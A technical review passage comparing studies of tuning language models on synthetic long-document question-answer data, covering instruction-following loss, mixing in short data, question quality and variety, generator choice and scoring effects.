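On CRAG, SelfAug raised the IFEval score from 48.8 to 62.1, still almost 10 points below the original model's. It also raised the task score from 8.8 to 10.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Matching the outputs of the attention blocks, the feed-forward layers or all layers instead left IFEval between 47 and 51. LongReD recovered most of its lost performance by matching hidden states, but during continued pretraining and only in selected layers.

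Using a larger model did not prevent the loss in instruction following. Ordinary tuning on CRAG lowered the IFEval score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 79.7 to 45.8 and that of the 72-billion-parameter version from 83.7 to 52.9. With SelfAug, the scores were 67.5 and 62.9.

Huang and colleagues warn that comparing predictions at every token requires too many computing resources to be practical beyond 32,000 tokens. They suggest comparing predictions only at the most important tokens but didn't test this, so there is no evidence yet that SelfAug works on book-length inputs.

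### Mixing short instructions back in

The simpler countermeasure is to replay short instructions during training. Huang and colleagues tried a version in which the model writes these instructions itself. When such examples made up about a tenth of the training data, the IFEval score recovered from 48.8 to 58.0, but the CRAG score fell from 8.8 to 6.2.

The self-written examples came from Magpie, which gives an instruction-tuned model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then continues with a plausible request. *LongMagpie* puts a document before the marker, so the model writes a question about the document. A program then surrounds the document with up to ten random ones to lengthen the input.

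Gao and colleagues used this data to tune the version of Llama 3 8B that *NExtLong* had extended to 512,000 tokens. To protect its short-context performance, they mixed in UltraChat conversations by a procedure they call p-Mix:

1. Start a training sequence of up to 64,000 tokens with one short instruction.
2. With a probability of 0.4, add a long example. Otherwise, add another short one.
3. Repeat the second step until the sequence is full.

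The table compares p-Mix with other ways of using the same two data sets. The long average covers HELMET, RULER and LongBench v2. The short average covers seven tests of common sense, reading, science and logic.

| Tuning data | Long tests | Short tests |
|---|---|---|
| LongMagpie only | 62.56 | 62.37 |
| UltraChat first, then LongMagpie | 60.75 | 61.89 |
| Both, shuffled together | 60.90 | 64.04 |
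| Both, with p-Mix | 61.60 | 64.10 |
| UltraChat only | 58.27 | 64.43 |

Mixing the two data sets raised the short-test average almost to the level of UltraChat alone and lowered the long-test average by about a point. Training on them one after the other gave lower averages than mixing on both sets of tests, so short instructions seem to help only if they remain in the training data while the model learns from long ones.

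p-Mix is distinctive in starting every sequence with a short instruction, but this probably has no effect. Gao and colleagues stop examples in the same sequence from attending to one another, and RoPE depends only on the distance between tokens, so the order of the examples should hardly matter. p-Mix beats plain shuffling by 0.06 points on the short tests and 0.7 points on the long tests, and most of the 0.7 comes from about nine questions in LongBench v2. When the probability of a long example was changed to 0.6 or 0.8, adding the opening instruction lowered the average on both sets of tests.

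The share of short data does matter, though its effect is small. Raising the probability of a long example from 0.2 to 0.8 steadily lowered the average score on short tasks from 64.39 to 63.33. Long examples have about 6,000 tokens and short ones about 1,200, so even at a probability of 0.4, long examples supply more than three-quarters of the tokens. A fairly small proportion of short text was therefore enough to keep the loss small.

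Mixing doesn't always reduce long-context performance. Tuning on LongAlign alone gave averages of 56.12 on the long tests and 60.97 on the short ones. Adding UltraChat raised them to 60.36 and 64.17.

Gao and colleagues don't report the model's scores before tuning either. The earlier *NExtLong* study reported an average of 63.8 on seven short tests for a version with a 128,000-token window. If the tests and the model are close enough to compare, tuning on LongMagpie alone lowered the average by about 1.5 points and tuning on LongAlign lowered it by nearly 3, while the mixtures left it roughly unchanged. The seven tests don't include mathematics, code or IFEval, so they might not show the kind of damage Huang and colleagues found.

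### Trusting the supplied text too much

The Yandex model described earlier came to rely too much on the text in its input after training on synthetic document questions. Tuning on long instructions can have a similar effect.

*When Long Helps Short* tests this with false statements. One prompt contains the claim that Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA, followed by a question about whether it is in China. The model tuned on UltraChat gave the true answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and the model tuned on ChatQA2 did so 50 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller in other subjects, with scores of 59 against 34 per cent for technology, 65 against 44 for celebrities and 77 against 48 for sport.

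The ChatQA2 model hadn't forgotten the facts, since it did better than the UltraChat model on the tests of capitals and general knowledge. The prompt also says that the model "should know" the false statement, so a model that accepts it is arguably following instructions. The test measures whether a model relies on the prompt or on its training, and neither is always right. For example, someone who uploads a revised contract wants the model to use the terms in that contract.

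Mixing the two data sets shifted the preference gradually. With equal parts of each, the scores for technology, celebrities and sport were 39, 53 and 62. GSM8K scores were highest with the equal mixture, and MMLU scores with long data alone.

Irrelevant text is a clearer problem, because ignoring it is always right. Yandex measured its effect in four steps:

1. Take a factual question and retrieve related documents that don't contain the answer.
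2. Generate four example questions, with answers, that those documents do answer.
3. Show the model the four examples without documents, then ask the factual question.
4. Show it the same examples with their documents, then ask the factual question along with the documents that don't answer it.

The drop of 30 to 40 per cent is relative, so a model that answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly without documents would answer 36 to 42 per cent correctly with them. After Yandex added training questions with irrelevant documents, the same model would answer about 54 per cent correctly.

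The test is harsh because, in the condition with documents, the answers to all four examples are in the text, which encourages the model to take the fifth answer from there too. Yandex doesn't report the drop for a model trained without synthetic long data, so it's unclear how much of the 30 to 40 per cent drop that data caused. Still, changing the training data removed most of the drop, so the data clearly had a large influence. The fix is also easy to apply, since any existing question can be paired with the wrong documents.

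Yandex noticed another side effect when it added question-answer pairs from a search system to general pretraining. The answers to questions about age routinely included dates of birth and death, and the trained model then gave the wrong kind of answer to some questions. Given one example that mentioned Pushkin's year of birth, it answered a question about Lermontov's age with 1814, the year Lermontov was born. Rewriting the training pairs in more varied styles removed the problem in the cases that Yandex tried. Yandex gives a handful of examples rather than an error rate, but a standard benchmark would probably miss this kind of error.

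### Which of the conflicts are real

The studies differ in so many ways that some of their disagreements disappear when they are set side by side.

| Study | Model before tuning | Short data in the mixture | Scores before tuning | Mathematics, code or IFEval tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Long Helps Short* | Instruction-tuned, then trained on long text | None in the main comparison | Not given | Mathematics and code |
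| Chen and colleagues | Not instruction-tuned | None | Not given | Mathematics |
| Gao and colleagues | Not instruction-tuned | None, or UltraChat | Not given | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | None, or self-written | Given | All three |

The starting model probably explains the largest gap. After tuning on LongMIT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 59.4 on GSM8K in *When Long Helps Short* and 21.1 in *LongForge*. Meta had already instruction-tuned the first model, so it could set out a solution, while the second had to learn from LongMIT's brief replies how to answer. The test settings may also have differed. For both reasons, the 38-point gap is weak evidence on whether long data is harmful.

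The choice of tests explains much of another disagreement. ChatQA2 scored 4.9 points higher than UltraChat in *When Long Helps Short* but 0.9 points lower in *LongMagpie*. Mathematics and code account for three-quarters of ChatQA2's lead in the first study, and the second didn't test either. Differences between the starting models may account for the rest.

The conflict between *SelfAug* and *WildLong* is harder to explain. Both studies tuned models that could already follow instructions, added no short data in their main runs, and compared scores before and after tuning. Huang and colleagues' model lost 23 points on IFEval after tuning on CRAG, but *WildLong*'s average over five tests, including IFEval, didn't fall. A 23-point loss on one test would have lowered that average by more than 4 points unless other scores rose. Short data doesn't seem to be the deciding factor, since Wang and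 colleagues' model lost more than 11 points on IFEval despite half a million short instructions.

Varied requests may help preserve general performance, because *WildLong* imitates many kinds of real request and CRAG contains only factual questions. Huang and colleagues' second data set, RAG-Instruct, covers a wider range of situations, and after ordinary LoRA tuning on it the model scored 63.8 on IFEval instead of 48.8. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for that data set, and *WildLong*'s learning rate was low too, so either the varied data or the low learning rate could have protected the model.

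## How much the quality of the question-answer pairs matters

The public data sets that Chen and colleagues compared at Tencent differ even more in their effect on long tasks than on short ones. After tuning on 2,048 examples from one of seven sets, Qwen3.5 4B averaged from 41.0 to 54.7 on six long tests, depending on the set.

Better questions and answers are the obvious explanation, but this is hard to test because developers usually judge quality with a single score or a pass-or-fail check while they generate the data. These checks don't record which parts of the document an answer uses or which step of its reasoning is wrong. Chen and colleagues built LongForge to measure these separately.

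### Four measurements of one example

A program first splits the document into chunks of up to 1,200 characters. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, looks through every chunk for passages that support the answer, then links these pieces of evidence to the sentences of the answer. Each link is a step, in which evidence or earlier sentences lead to a new sentence. The program then computes four numbers:

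breadth = number of distinct pieces of evidence used

depth = number of steps in the longest chain from evidence to a sentence that answers the question

correctness = supported steps / all steps

completeness = parts of the question answered / all parts of the question

In an invented example, a long company report gives the sales and costs of two factories, in Leeds and York, and mentions in another chapter that Leeds has installed new machines. The question is which factory made more profit, by how much, why, and whether the difference will last. The answer has four sentences.

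| Sentence in the answer | What it draws on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leeds made a profit of £3 million. | Leeds's sales, Leeds's costs | Yes |
| 2. York made a profit of £2 million. | York's sales, York's costs | Yes |
| 3. Leeds therefore made £1 million more. | Sentences 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 4. The new machines explain the difference. | Sentence 3, the passage on the machines | No |

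Breadth is 5, counting the two sales figures, the two cost figures and the passage on the machines. Depth is 3, because the longest chain runs from Leeds's sales through sentences 1 and 3 to sentence 4. Correctness is 3/4, because the claim that the machines raised profits isn't in the report. Completeness is 3/4, because the answer doesn't cover whether the difference will last.

Sentence 4 is unsupported, but it still adds to the depth and counts as an answer to "why". A fifth sentence that paraphrased the third would add no depth, because the method merges paraphrases. If the fifth sentence were instead unrelated to the report, it would not lower correctness, because it would belong to no step. An answer can therefore have perfect correctness and still contain an invented sentence. Chen and colleagues count such sentences separately.

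### What the public data sets contain

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 random examples from each of the seven sets and could analyse 6,834 of them. The median answer used 5 pieces of evidence. On average, the evidence came from 12.1 per cent of a document's chunks, and in LongMIT, which has the longest documents, from only 2.5 per cent. Evidence use grew very slowly with length, roughly as

chunks used ∝ (chunks in the document)^0.15

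If a document is ten times as long, the answer therefore uses evidence from only 10^0.15, or about 1.41, times as many chunks. The share of the document that the answer uses falls to about a seventh of what it was.

Chen and colleagues call this a defect, but whether it is one depends on the purpose. Someone who asks about one clause of a contract needs only that clause, and the rest of the contract makes the search realistic. Still, a model trained on such examples gets far more practice at finding information than at combining it.

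The answers also contain little written reasoning. In 43.4 per cent of the examples, the answer comes straight from the evidence with no intermediate step, and 82.2 per cent have at most two steps. This depth of written reasoning doesn't measure how hard a question is, because an answer that correctly gives only a name has a depth of 1 even if the question is difficult. Depth is also almost unrelated to breadth (a correlation of 0.07), so data that draws on more of the document doesn't necessarily contain more reasoning.

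Of the reasoning steps, 23.3 per cent do not follow from the material they draw on, and fewer than half of the examples have every step supported. Completeness is higher, averaging 91.3 per cent, but 82.4 per cent of the questions ask for only one thing, so for most questions it measures only whether the answer gives that one thing.

These figures depend on a language model's judgement, so two doctoral students independently checked 346 examples. By the stricter student's count, the measurements were right or nearly right in 99.7 per cent of cases for breadth, 98.0 for completeness, 97.4 for depth and 89.6 for correctness. The students also disagreed most about correctness.

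Agreement on individual steps was 92.8 per cent. Disagreement about the other 7 per cent or so is too small to account for the 23.3 per cent of steps that the model labelled unsupported. But the students worked from graphs that the program had already built, so the audit is a weaker check on whether the program missed evidence elsewhere in the document.

### What raised the scores on long tasks

Chen and colleagues then used the measurements to make new data. A generator model reads a whole document, writes five questions that need evidence from different places, and answers them. If an answer has too many unsupported steps or leaves part of the question unanswered, the program reports the fault and the generator tries again, up to three times. The pass rate was 87.5 per cent on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent after the retries. Of the examples in the public sets, 55.5 per cent would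 have passed.

LongForge-1 takes one pair from each document and favours answers with more evidence and more steps. LongForge-N puts all the accepted pairs about a document into one conversation. On average, each conversation uses about half of its document. The breadth and depth in the table for LongForge-N are for whole conversations.

| Training data | Mean breadth | Mean depth | Llama 3.1 8B, six long tests | Qwen3.5 4B, six long tests |
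|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEALONG | 4.1 | 1.8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| LongFaith | 3.5 | 2.1 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| LongAlpaca | 11.2 | 2.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| LongAlign | 6.3 | 1.6 | 41.3 | 50.3 |
| LongReward | 12.4 | 1.6 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| LongMIT | 6.4 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 51.8 |
| LongMagpie | 6.5 | 1.9 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| LongForge-1 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| LongForge-N | 95.5 | 4.4 | 50.6 | 57.9 |

The two new sets beat LongMagpie, the best of the earlier ones, by 2.2 to 4.7 points. To find out how much of this came from breadth and depth, Chen and colleagues chose pairs with less evidence and fewer steps from the same pool of accepted pairs. With these pairs, Qwen's average fell 1.16 points, from 56.90 to 55.74. Scores varied by only about 0.1 between training runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

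Even that figure may be a slight overestimate. The low-breadth version matched the public sets' median of 5 pieces of evidence, but its mean was lower (4.4 against 7.2). Answers with more evidence and more steps are presumably longer too, but Chen and colleagues don't report the answer lengths for this version.

The low-breadth version still beat LongMagpie by one point. The gap could come from the newer generator, the instructions for writing questions, the mixture of documents, or the checks on correctness and completeness. Chen and colleagues never trained a model on unchecked pairs, so the contribution of correctness is unknown.

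The public sets provide little evidence that correctness matters much for these tests. LongAlign has the highest share of supported steps, at 90.5 per cent in the average example, but it came fourth of the seven on Llama and fifth on Qwen. LongMagpie came first on both, although 29 per cent of its examples had more unsupported steps than supported ones, and 13.5 per cent of its answers gave nothing the question asked for. In *Generalizing From Short to Long*, adding LongAlign to a set of short instructions lowered Llama 3.1's LongBench average from 23.4 to 19.6.

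The data sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that correctness is unimportant. LongMagpie's answers, for example, are about four times as long as LongAlign's. Unsupported steps may also do harm that these tests miss, because a model that learns to make claims its document doesn't support could still find the right passage and be marked correct.

LongForge is a weak test of correctness for another reason. The program accepts an answer with six or more steps if at least three-quarters of the steps are supported, and 94 per cent of accepted answers are that long. Also, the same DeepSeek model wrote and judged the answers. Stricter checking would take a lot of compute, since each accepted pair already takes about 137 model calls, nearly all for measurement.

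More examples of the same kind barely helped. Training Qwen on 8,192 LongForge-1 examples instead of 2,048 raised its average by 0.12 points. Training it on LongForge-N, which groups a similar number of pairs into 2,048 conversations, gave an average 0.85 points higher than training on the 8,192 separate examples. Models seem to learn more from several questions that together cover a document than from the same number asked separately. Grouping also saves computation, because the model processes each document only once.

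The averages hide a large loss on LongBench's code tasks, where the Qwen models trained on LongForge-1 and LongForge-N scored 50.5 and 51.6, while those trained on public sets scored between 63 and 71. The Llama models showed no such drop. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the Qwen drop, but it matters to developers who want a model to read code.

### Does a stronger generator help?

If quality mattered greatly, a stronger generator should produce a clearly better model. To test this, He and colleagues generated their questions about books with three different models and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set. The table gives InfiniteBench scores from the first stage of training, at 180,000 tokens, and MMLU scores from the 650,000-token stage. The third column is recalculated from the individual scores.

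| Generator | InfiniteBench, all eight tasks | Without key-value retrieval | Multiple-choice questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.31 | 52.54 | 68.00 | 68.21 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 59.45 | 55.28 | 74.00 | 65.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.65 | 54.24 | 63.33 | 64.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.22 | 53.18 | 58.00 | 65.93 |

A generator about a tenth the size of the largest did almost as well on the overall average, and He et al. conclude that their method doesn't depend on a large generator. But key-value retrieval again accounts for most of the gain. With that task excluded, the data Llama wrote for itself added only 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the largest model's data.

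The difference is larger on the multiple-choice questions about long texts. Data from the 72-billion-parameter generator raised the score by 6 points, while data from the two smaller generators lowered it by 5 and 10. With only 150 questions, any one of these results could be partly luck, but the large generator's data led by at least 9 points at all three stages that He and colleagues compared. On a dialogue task, however, the smaller generators' data did better.

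The choice of generator hardly affected general performance. All three models lost between 2 and 4 points on MMLU, and the one trained on Llama's own questions lost the least.

Chen and colleagues also replaced their generator with a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B. The average score on long tasks rose by 0.31 points, well within the variation between runs. But DeepSeek still checked every answer, and a good checker can make up for a weaker generator by rejecting its mistakes. The ProLong researchers had no such checker. They found that a larger generator reduced the harm from synthetic data but did not produce an overall gain.

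Which model writes the answers can matter more than which model writes the questions. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, three large models answered the same questions, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model was trained on each set of answers, including the written reasoning. It was tested on CL-bench, which requires a model to apply rules, facts or procedures from a supplied document. An answer earns credit only if it meets every requirement on a grading checklist. Before training, the Qwen3.6 model scored 13.7.

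| Model that wrote the answers | Its own score | Student's score | Its median reasoning length, in tokens | Student's median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |

The student trained on data from Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, scored lowest, though only by a tenth of a point. The study suggests that this happened because the students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning almost exactly. Kimi-K3 can solve a hard task in few words, but a smaller model that reasons as briefly skips checks it needs.

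In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who refuses to discuss personal matters, and the user asked whether he had a spare screw at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and overlooked the rule about personal questions. The Qwen teacher's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one, and followed the one about personal questions.

The teacher also affected general performance. The student's IFEval score fell from 94.2 to 88.8 after training on GLM-5.2's answers, but rose to 95.1 after training on the Qwen teacher's. On AdvancedIF, a harder test of following instructions, the score fell from 59.6 to 50.6 with GLM-5.2's answers and rose to 62.9 with the Qwen teacher's. The questions and documents were the same, so the loss came from the answers, not from the length of the inputs. The Qwen teacher belongs to the student's own model family, which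 may have helped, but the study doesn't test that.

### Does the question need the document?

A question-answer pair teaches a model little about reading if the model could have answered correctly without the document. *Generalizing From Short to Long* proposes testing for this by tuning one copy of a model on the questions with their documents and another copy on the same questions without them. If both improve equally, the first copy learned nothing from the documents.

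Zhu and colleagues ran this test on questions that GPT-4o-mini had written about real documents, and adding the documents brought no further improvement. Adding the document did improve the results with context synthesis, where the generator writes a document to fit a question written by a person. The machine-written questions seem to have taught Llama 3.1 something about the form of the answers but little about using long inputs.

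Those questions with their documents had raised the LongBench average by only 2 points, so there was little benefit to explain. The generator also had to write each question from a whole document with a short, general prompt, so the result may not apply to methods that build questions from selected passages, as He and colleagues do. But when Zhu and colleagues used more specific prompts, asking for summaries or multi-step questions to match each test, the trained model did worse than with the general prompt.

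Well-known documents are a further problem because a generator may answer from memory and write reasoning that barely refers to the text. *Learning to Learn from Context* addresses this by altering 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and game manuals. A model renames people and things, changes numbers, renumbers sections and reorders lists. Without seeing the document, one model answered questions about a technical standard perfectly before the alterations and scored close to zero after them.

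A filter then checks that each question depends on the altered text. The teacher answers once with the document and once without, and a judge marks both answers against a list of requirements. The filter keeps the question if the answer with the document meets at least 60 per cent of the requirements, the answer without it meets at most 30 per cent, and the two scores differ by at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed at first, and the generator tried once to replace each of them.

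Removing the filter lowered the trained model's CL-bench score from 19.2 to 17.8, with 3,000 examples in each case. This is the only direct test of a quality check in these studies. The difference is about 27 of 1,899 tasks, which suggests that filtering helps, but it is small enough that repeating the training might change it.

The full data set of 9,625 examples had a much larger effect.

| CL-bench tasks | Before training | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
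|---|---|---|---|
| About public documents | 9.0 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| About fictional or unclear documents | 17.5 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| All tasks | 13.7 | 22.8 | 24.6 |

The model improved most on fictional documents, where memory could not have helped. This is consistent with it having learned to answer from the text, although the tasks about public documents may simply be harder. The study didn't include a model trained on unaltered versions of the same documents, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from altering them. The teacher did reason for longer about altered documents, using a median of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,600 for a sample of unaltered ones.

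Unlike LongForge, this data kept helping as the amount grew. The student scored 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with all 9,625. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the student is much larger than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and each example includes a long piece of reasoning.

### More kinds of question

Questions can be too alike even when they are all correct and can't be answered without their documents. *LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out 32 types of task, such as putting events in order and tracing connections through code. Of these, 12 depend on evidence in one place and 20 on evidence from across the text. For each task, a generator extracts relevant passages, links them by relations such as cause or time, and writes a question that needs all the linked passages. The answer quotes the evidence for every step.

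Yuan and colleagues tuned two base models on 2,000 of these examples and averaged their scores on LongBench questions, LongBench v2 and LooGLE, another long-document benchmark. They then removed parts of the method.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full LongCrafter | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| No quotations in the answers | 39.9 | 41.6 |
| Only tasks with evidence across the text | 37.9 | 40.6 |
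| Only common types of task | 37.4 | 38.9 |
| Only tasks with evidence in one place | 36.9 | 38.9 |
| No linked evidence | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| LongFaith, the best earlier set | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Variety seems to matter a great deal. Restricting the data to common types of task lowered performance by about 7 points, and training on only difficult questions was nearly as bad as training on only easy ones. These effects are several times larger than the 1.16 points Chen and colleagues found for breadth and depth.

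Part of the loss may come from wrongly formatted answers rather than poorer understanding. On LongBench v2, the models trained on the three restricted mixtures scored between 18.6 and 19.9 per cent, worse than guessing, probably because they often failed to give an answer in the required form. Without LongBench v2, the loss from less variety is still more than 6 points on both models, but each version was trained only once.

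The largest drop, from removing the linked evidence, is harder to interpret. Without that evidence, both models scored lower than they did with any earlier data set in the comparison, including data sets built without such links. Yuan and colleagues inspected 100 of the examples and found about 30 clearly poor, with easy questions, unfaithful answers or faulty reasoning. Because their method was designed around linked evidence, the drop doesn't show how much such evidence would add to a sound method designed without it. Yuan and colleagues also used a model to discard ambiguous questions and questions without a unique answer, but didn't test how this affected the results.

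### More steps in each question

In *CGMIS*, Sun, Tang and colleagues control the number of reasoning steps directly. A model extracts concepts from a book and connects those that are related or appear together. A program then follows a path through the connections, and the generator writes a question whose answer is the last concept on the path. A path might run from a ship to its captain, the captain's sister, her house and the village where it stands. The question would ask for the village without naming the captain, the sister or the house. Answering it takes four steps, or "hops".

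Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 questions at each number of hops. Its LongBench average rose from 50.2 with one-hop questions to 53.1 with four-hop questions. The original model scored 52.0, so the simplest questions made it worse and the hardest improved it by only about a point. With 2,000 examples instead of 1,000, the average fell to 51.7, also below the original.

Mixing one-hop and four-hop questions gave the best average score of the mixtures tested, while equal shares of one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions hurt performance. As with LongCrafter, a few easy questions seem useful alongside difficult ones, but the right proportion isn't clear.

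To separate the effect of the questions from that of the documents, Sun and colleagues also wrote new four-hop questions about LongMIT's documents and compared them with LongMIT's own. With the new questions, Llama's average rose from 46.4 to 50.8 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 39.4 to 40.6. But scores on questions about several documents hardly changed (42.3 and 42.4 for Llama, 44.0 both times for Qwen), which weakens the evidence that the new multi-hop questions are better. Llama's gain came largely from summarising, where its score rose from 17.8 to 27.4, and from code.

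Questions about connected facts probably didn't teach Llama to summarise. It had scored 28.2 on summarising before any of this training, so LongMIT's data probably damaged that ability and the new data did not. LongMIT's short answers may have encouraged the model to write too little. Sun and colleagues attribute the better results to the traceable paths and to having the generator check its own questions, but they never trained a model on unchecked questions.

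### The ranking depends on the marking

LongFaith ranked best among the earlier data sets in Yuan and colleagues' comparison but second worst on Llama in Chen and colleagues'. Both groups tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 LongFaith examples. On LongBench questions that span several documents, Yuan and colleagues' model averaged about 65, while Chen and colleagues' model scored 3.

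A difference that large almost certainly comes from the marking. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each answer was correct. LongBench's usual word-overlap score penalises long answers, and LongFaith teaches a model to write out its reasoning. Suppose the reference is a two-word name and the model gives it correctly in a reply of 120 words. The usual score combines precision, here 2/120, with recall, here 1:

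score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/120) × 1 / (2/120 + 1) = 0.033

That is 3.3 out of 100 for a correct answer. LongFaith's results on Chen and colleagues' other tests are mixed. With Qwen, it scored highest of the seven public sets on LongBench v2 and HELMET, but lowest on RULER. It also has the greatest depth of the seven, so written reasoning may be more useful than LongFaith's overall ranking suggests.
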